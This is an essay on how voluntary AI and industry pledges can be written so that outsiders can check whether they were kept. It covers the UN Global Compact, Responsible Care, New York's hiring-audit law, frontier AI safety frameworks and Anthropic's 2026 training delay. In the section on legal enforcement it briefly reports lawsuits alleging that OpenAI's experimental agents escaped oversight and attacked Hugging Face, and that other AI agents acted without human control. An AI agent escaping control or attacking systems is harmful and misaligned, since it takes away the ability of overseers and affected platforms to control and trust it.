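The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, encourages companies to follow principles on human rights, labor, the environment and corruption. To join, a company needs only a letter of support from its chief executive. It must then submit a yearly progress report with a statement of continued support, a description of practical steps and any measurement of results. The Compact does not verify the reports. For most of its first decade, a new member could submit nothing for four years before the Compact removed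 it from the list. In 2009, the Compact shortened this to two years.

Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, followed nearly 3,000 American firms from 2000 to 2010 and compared members of the UN Global Compact with non-members. Firms that join may already differ from the rest, so Berliner and Prakash used several methods to account for that, including matching members with similar non-members. Members did worse than non-members on aspects of human rights and environmental performance that are costly to change, and improved only on more superficial ones.

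For AI pledges, this is a reason not to treat delivery of an easy item as a sign of wider compliance. It doesn't show that missing a progress report predicts poor conduct, because the main comparison doesn't separate members that reported from those that didn't. Comparing the firms that the Compact removed with members that kept reporting would test that claim much more directly.

Responsible Care is the American chemical industry's safety and environmental program. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and other accidents had damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to follow over 100 management practices and send the association a yearly self-assessment signed by the chief executive. But the pollution code did not require members to cut waste by any set amount, so a program to save office paper could technically satisfy it. By the time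 of the main study, the association had not expelled any member for breaking the rules.

That study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), covers 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox took each facility's toxic emissions from government records, gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, and compared the total with what they would expect for a facility of that size and type. The number of participating firms in the study grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

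Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to participate in Responsible Care, and in the main models participants then improved more slowly than non-participants. In models that tracked changes within each firm or facility, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but those models rely on firms joining or leaving, and few did during the period. The results suggest that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, while the evidence that it slowed them down is weaker.

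The study has a big advantage over the White House scores because its outcome comes from reports that the law required of both members and non-members, so a firm could not improve its result by writing more about its good practices. The firms still wrote these reports themselves, and King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. No comparable public record of AI harms or safety failures covers all 16 White House signatories.

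Responsible Care added third-party monitoring in 2005. Berliner and Prakash cite research by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, who found that members then began to pollute less than non-members. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities now undergo some form of third-party check. If monitoring caused the change, membership became a better sign of good conduct once compliance was harder to fake. Outside checks could also make cheap items in AI pledges a better sign of good conduct, but a developer's willingness to pause is much harder to measure than a chemical plant's emissions.

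### Data that would settle the question

For now, a missed cheap item is a good reason to ask a signatory questions, but it is weak evidence that the signatory is failing elsewhere. A better test would need many more signatories. Suppose 60% of those that missed the cheap item fail a certain costly one, compared with 30% of those that delivered the cheap item. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 42 signatories in each group, and New Zealand's Charter has only 29 in total.

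Australia's transparency statements are a larger sample. Weatherall and colleagues could compare the 11 statements that did not mention an accountable official with the other 99 on a harder item, such as explaining how humans oversee the AI. But 11 is a small group, and both items would come from the same document, so an agency that wrote very little would miss both.

This problem is worse in the Brennan Center's ratings of the elections accord. Sending a progress report takes little effort, so it would be an ideal item to test, but the Center based its ratings on those same reports. A company that sent none was therefore almost certain to do badly on everything else.

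A convincing study would therefore measure the outcome without relying on signatories' own accounts. Researchers could ask every signatory of a charter for its contact point on the same day, and record whether each agency that lacked one had forgotten, had refused or had no algorithms to discuss. A year later, independent auditors who had not seen the answers could examine how the agencies managed their riskiest algorithms. The researchers would then compare agencies of similar size and risk, because agencies with more staff might be more likely to have a contact point. They would also have to keep secret which item they were checking until they had collected the answers, or agencies might deliver it just for the study.

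## How to write a pledge whose delivery can be checked

A researcher had to send New Zealand's agencies a legal request to learn whether they had named a contact person. The two scorers of the White House commitments disagreed on almost a quarter of their first verdicts. Better wording would have prevented much of this difficulty. A pledge item is easy to check if its text settles eight points before anyone signs.

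### The eight parts of a checkable item

| Part | What the text should settle | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | One organization and one job title | Nobody takes on the task |
| What they do | An act with a visible result and minimum contents | A page of borrowed text counts as delivery |
| For which systems | A test of scope that outsiders can apply | Signatories quietly exempt themselves |
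| By when | A calendar date, and a date for each renewal | The item is never late |
| Where the proof appears | One public address, linked from a central list | The proof exists but people can't find it |
| Who checks | A named body that publishes its results | Signatories grade themselves |
| What silence counts as | The verdict when a checker finds nothing | Trackers get different rates from the same facts |
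| How changes are recorded | Dated versions that stay online, with reasons | A signatory weakens the item unnoticed |

Naming a checker matters because companies tend to judge their own delivery generously. Meta said it had kept the White House promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce counted its bug bounty as delivery without saying that it covered the company's own AI. Both companies could defend their reading of the text, so the drafters are partly to blame.

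A pledge also needs an end date. The companies that signed the White House commitments said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. California now regulates some of those issues but not others, so a company could argue that part of its pledge has expired, and a checker couldn't tell from the pledge's text whether the company was right.

An item should also suit the organizations that sign it. Meta and Microsoft took on different duties in the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse because they run different platforms. Negotiating separate duties takes longer than negotiating one text for everybody, but it leaves fewer items that don't apply to a signatory.

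### When organizations decide whether a rule covers them

Outsiders can't always tell whether New York City's law on automated hiring, Local Law 144, applies to an employer, because the law's scope can depend on facts that only the employer knows. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring software to get a yearly independent audit for bias, post a summary and notify candidates. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that can depend on whether the employer gives the tool's score more weight than any other criterion.

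In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required postings at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 employers might have been breaking the law, using software in a way the law doesn't cover, or using none at all. A missing audit report therefore doesn't show that an employer broke the law, and the 5% is not a compliance rate.

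A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, suggests that some of the silent employers were probably breaking the law. The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, which is not surprising, since applicants rarely know how an employer scored them.

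The law's scope is unclear even though it carries fines, so adding a penalty doesn't fix that problem. A better rule would require every employer above a certain size to post either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Posting neither would then be a violation, and an investigator could check whether a statement was true. Voluntary pledges can include the same requirement with almost no extra effort.

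Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is clearer about where the proof must appear. Federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system that makes or supports decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire that rates the system's impact from level I to IV, and higher levels require stronger safeguards. Departments must publish the results on the government's open data portal, so anyone checking knows where to look.

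But a single portal doesn't show which assessments are missing. In April 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University released a register of 303 automated tools, nearly all of them federal, when the portal held only about 18 assessments. The gap exaggerates noncompliance, because the directive doesn't cover tools that play no part in decisions about people, or systems that predate April 2020. Still, nobody outside government could tell how many assessments were overdue.

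In November 2025 the Canadian government published its own register of more than 400 AI systems. A checker can now compare the register with the portal and ask departments about each system that has no assessment there. Many of those systems will be exempt, but the departments will have to explain why.

### The New Zealand contact point, rewritten

| Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|
| Agencies will retain human oversight by "nominating a point of contact for public inquiries about algorithms". | By 31 January 2021, the senior manager responsible for algorithms at each signatory will publish the job title and email address of an official who answers public questions about algorithms. The details will appear on the signatory's main contact page. This applies to every signatory, whatever algorithms it uses. Every February, Stats NZ will check each page and send a test question, and it will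 publish the results in March. If the page shows no contact, or nobody replies within ten working days, the signatory has not delivered. The page will show the date of each change of contact. |

Agencies already name that manager when they sign the New Zealand government's form.

A checker opens the page, sends a question and waits for a reply. An agency delivers if the page lists a contact and someone replies. An agency without algorithms can say so in its reply, so no agency can claim that the item doesn't apply. At ten minutes per agency, checking all 29 signatories would take about five hours.

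The new wording is stricter in that the contact must be published. Te Hiringa Mahara named a director as its contact when the researcher asked, but it would fail the new wording if the name appeared only in its reply. That seems fair, because people can't use a contact they can't find. Publishing one is feasible. Weatherall and colleagues note that the Australian Research Council's AI statement gives the name, phone number and email address of its accountable official. A job title is enough, and it stays accurate when the official leaves.

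### The White House bug bounty, rewritten

| Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|
| Companies commit to "bounties systems, contests, or prizes to incent the responsible disclosure of weaknesses", or "to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". | Within six months of signing, the company's head of security will open a program that pays outsiders who privately report unsafe behavior in its AI models. A new program, an extension of an old one and an invitation-only program all count. The program will cover every generative model that the company offers to customers. Published rules will list those models, the kinds of flaws that qualify, the range of payments and how to apply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will link to all the rules from one public page and check them yearly. A model missing from the rules counts as not covered, and a company without published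 rules has not delivered. A company that offers no generative model will publish a statement to that effect on its website. Old versions of the rules will stay online with their dates. |

A checker compares the models in the company's product catalog with the models in its bounty rules. If the rules list every model and include unsafe behavior, the company has delivered. If some models are missing, it has partly delivered.

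Google's extension of its existing program would count in full, but Apple's bounty for its cloud computing system would still not count. Cohere could keep its program closed to the public but would have to publish the rules. Reading one page would settle whether OpenAI's bounty covered its models. Palantir could publish a statement that it offers no generative model, and a reader could check that statement against the company's products.

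The rewrite no longer lets a company keep the promise by holding a single contest, which might suit a small developer better than running a permanent program. Drafters who want to allow contests can add them to the list of what counts and set a minimum frequency.

### The Seoul safety framework, rewritten

| Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|
| Companies will show how they have met the commitments by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. | By 10 February 2025, or six months after signing if that is later, the chief executive will publish a final safety framework on the company's website. It will cover the company's most capable model and any more capable model it develops later. For each severe risk, it will give a danger threshold, a test for that threshold, the safeguards due at that level, and the conditions for stopping development and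 deployment. Within 30 days of each deadline, the British government will publish a table showing which of these elements each framework contains. A draft counts as not delivered, and so does a missing document. The company will keep every version online with its reasons for each change, and will announce any weaker threshold or stopping condition 30 days before it takes effect. |

This check takes some judgment, so two people should separately look for each element in each framework, note the page where they found it, and compare their answers. The table would list each company's missing elements, which would distinguish an incomplete framework from an absent one.

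xAI's February 2025 draft would count as not delivered, and its August version as late at best. For IBM and Samsung, a checker could look for the elements without first deciding whether their documents deserve to be called frameworks. The four companies that joined days before the summit would have had until August 2025. No company could avoid the item by saying that its models are not at the frontier, because every developer has a most capable model. A company with modest models could explain in a few pages why they fall far below each threshold.

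A checker could use this table to confirm what a company has promised to do about a dangerous model, but would need access to the company to find out whether it keeps the promise.

### Proposals for lists, progress reports and outside reviews

Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, targeted at particular companies or kinds of company, and open to public verification. To make verification possible, they suggest that companies report six months after signing on what they did for each commitment. On that schedule, the first White House signatories would have reported in January 2024. The researchers hope that the reports would also distinguish what companies changed because of the pledge from what they would have done anyway.

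Anthropic has a web page that lists its commitments and the actions it has taken on each. Wang and colleagues praise the format but don't treat the page as proof of delivery. Other companies could copy the format with little effort, and a checker would then spend much less time searching.

Weatherall and colleagues mainly propose a central list of the agencies that Australia's transparency rule binds, with links to their statements. The DTA's register now provides this, and it took little new work because agencies already had to email their links to the DTA. The researchers also want someone to check whether the public can contact the accountable official, whether the statement makes clear that the agency uses AI, and whether it describes that use informatively. These checks would identify agencies that comply only formally, which the register can't do.

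For promises about conduct inside a company, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an independent reviewer examine whether a developer follows its own framework. Whether the framework is good enough is a separate question, which they leave to other reviews. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews. The proposal has three versions:

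| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company governs itself | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also operations and technical systems |
| Public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
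| Effect of a bad result | None | Delays some actions until a few key areas comply | Delays some actions until key areas comply |
| Timing | No fixed schedule | Yearly | Yearly |

The public would learn almost nothing from the minimalist version, because a company could fail a review and still announce that it took place. A pledge that relies on outside review should require at least the disclosure in the middle version, and it should name the reviewer or state how the company will choose one. A company that picks and pays its own reviewer has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

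*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes audits based on secure access to information that developers don't publish. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Stating the level in a pledge would help readers, because "independently audited" could otherwise mean anything from a week with selected documents to permanent access.

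### How law can back a pledge

A company that lies about keeping a voluntary pledge may break consumer protection law. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent ones. Precise wording makes such a lie easier to prove. A prosecutor could easily show that a company never opened a bounty program it claimed to run, but would struggle to prove that it does not "prioritize" safety.

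California is now testing this approach against OpenAI. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported the suit on 16 November. The suit follows a July attack by OpenAI's experimental agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The court has not yet decided whether the assurances were deceptive.

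Private groups are using the same statute. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask a court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI agents acted without human control.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, backs pledges more directly by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A promise that a company writes into its framework therefore becomes enforceable. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting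 companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

The Midas Project has alleged at least two breaches by OpenAI. The first, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, was the dispute over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and a court would have to interpret OpenAI's framework to settle it. The second, in September, is simpler because it depends mostly on whether certain documents exist. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not published them for its new Astra models.

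The California law also has gaps in scope. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reported that it did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other states that have enacted laws on frontier developers' transparency, frameworks and incident reports. California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

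Companies choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, but signatories can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. The European Commission has had the power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that departs from the code can still try to show compliance another way, so breaking the code is not automatically illegal.

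Under the code, the public also gets less evidence than the regulator does. Developers of the most capable models must send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, but they must publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The AI Office could therefore reach a conclusion that outsiders could not check.

### Anthropic's pledges of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing AI development (Amodei, 2026). The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. It would also wait 14 days before using new models to help improve later ones. Amodei describes these as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

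| Part | Delayed training run | 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What it does | Postpones pretraining by at least six weeks | Keeps a new model out of research on improving future models' capabilities |
| For which systems | Its next model | Each model that "advances the frontier" |
| By when | From November to January, or later if needed | For 14 days after training |
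| Where outsiders can see proof | Nowhere directly | Nowhere directly |
| Who could check | Evaluators with inside access | Evaluators with inside access |
| What silence would show | Nothing either way | Nothing either way |
| Possible changes | A longer delay | A longer wait |

Both pledges include a number, which makes them look more checkable than they are. Outsiders can't see when a training run starts, and they had no public record that Anthropic ever planned to start this one in November. The release date wouldn't show whether the company delayed the run, because releases slip for many reasons and an early release might be a different model.

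One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage of its normal cycle. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a sham pause. The risk of exposure is a reasonable deterrent, but the absence of a whistleblower is weak evidence that a company kept its word.

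The 14-day wait is harder to verify because it depends on several definitions. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it applies after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", so someone has to decide which models qualify. Training has several stages, which leaves the starting date open to interpretation. A researcher might also use the model for ordinary coding that helps to build its successor.

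The wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation, as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out. Anthropic calls the wait experimental and may lengthen it.

Verification matters more for the 14-day wait than for the delayed training run, because the wait's effect would build up with each new model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a forecasting model to estimate both delays. The delayed training run would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The wait would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress. These estimates are very uncertain.

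Anthropic already works with outsiders who could check both dates. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have roughly the access of an employee. METR's researchers have also reviewed its internal data and interviewed staff, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). They then published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If outsiders can publish that, they can probably confirm two dates without revealing trade secrets.

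Evaluators could check the delay by using computing records to confirm that no large pretraining run began before January. To make the wait checkable, Anthropic could log when it finished training each model and when it first used the model for capabilities research. Evaluators could compare the log with access records and publish the number of days between the two dates when the model is released. Anthropic could also write the wait into its safety framework, which would give California grounds to act if the company ignored it.

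### Objections to precise pledges

Precise pledges may attract fewer signatories. The EU code is some evidence for this, since Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But the code is long and has legal consequences, so it doesn't show that companies would refuse to name a contact or publish bounty rules. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, which set a firm deadline for a specific document.

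Drafters can limit the loss by keeping the broad aims in the main text and putting the precise items in an annex. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar, so that the public can still understand the pledge while specialists get the detail they need. Some organizations might sign only the main text, and a public list could show which ones. A small group of signatories with checkable promises is probably more useful than a large group without them, though a government that mainly wants to start a conversation may reasonably prefer the large group.

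Precise items can also draw effort toward paperwork, as Australia's copied transparency statements show, and signatories can deliver visible items mainly for display. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews take up managers' time and that some of the costs are the same however small the review, which hurts small companies most. These are good reasons to keep the list short and to prefer items that require an act over items that require a document. A test question to a mailbox, for example, shows whether someone is there to answer it. Where a document is necessary, checking the contents of a random sample would make copying riskier without a full review of every signatory.

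Security is the most serious objection. A detailed description of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief, and reviewers can leak what they see. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case, a person found a weakness during a security review of Amazon's cloud service and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data.

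Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and keeping sensitive documents in a secure room. Banks and cloud providers already accept outside security reviews, partly because reviewers find weaknesses that the company can fix. The public needs only the reviewer's verdict and its date.

Companies can also disclose some information without a reviewer. At least one company earned each of the White House points for protecting model weights through what it published, so other companies could probably publish as much. For the most sensitive measures, a pledge should say that the public will have to rely on a named reviewer. If the parties can't agree on one, they should present the item as an aim, so nobody mistakes it for a promise outsiders can check.
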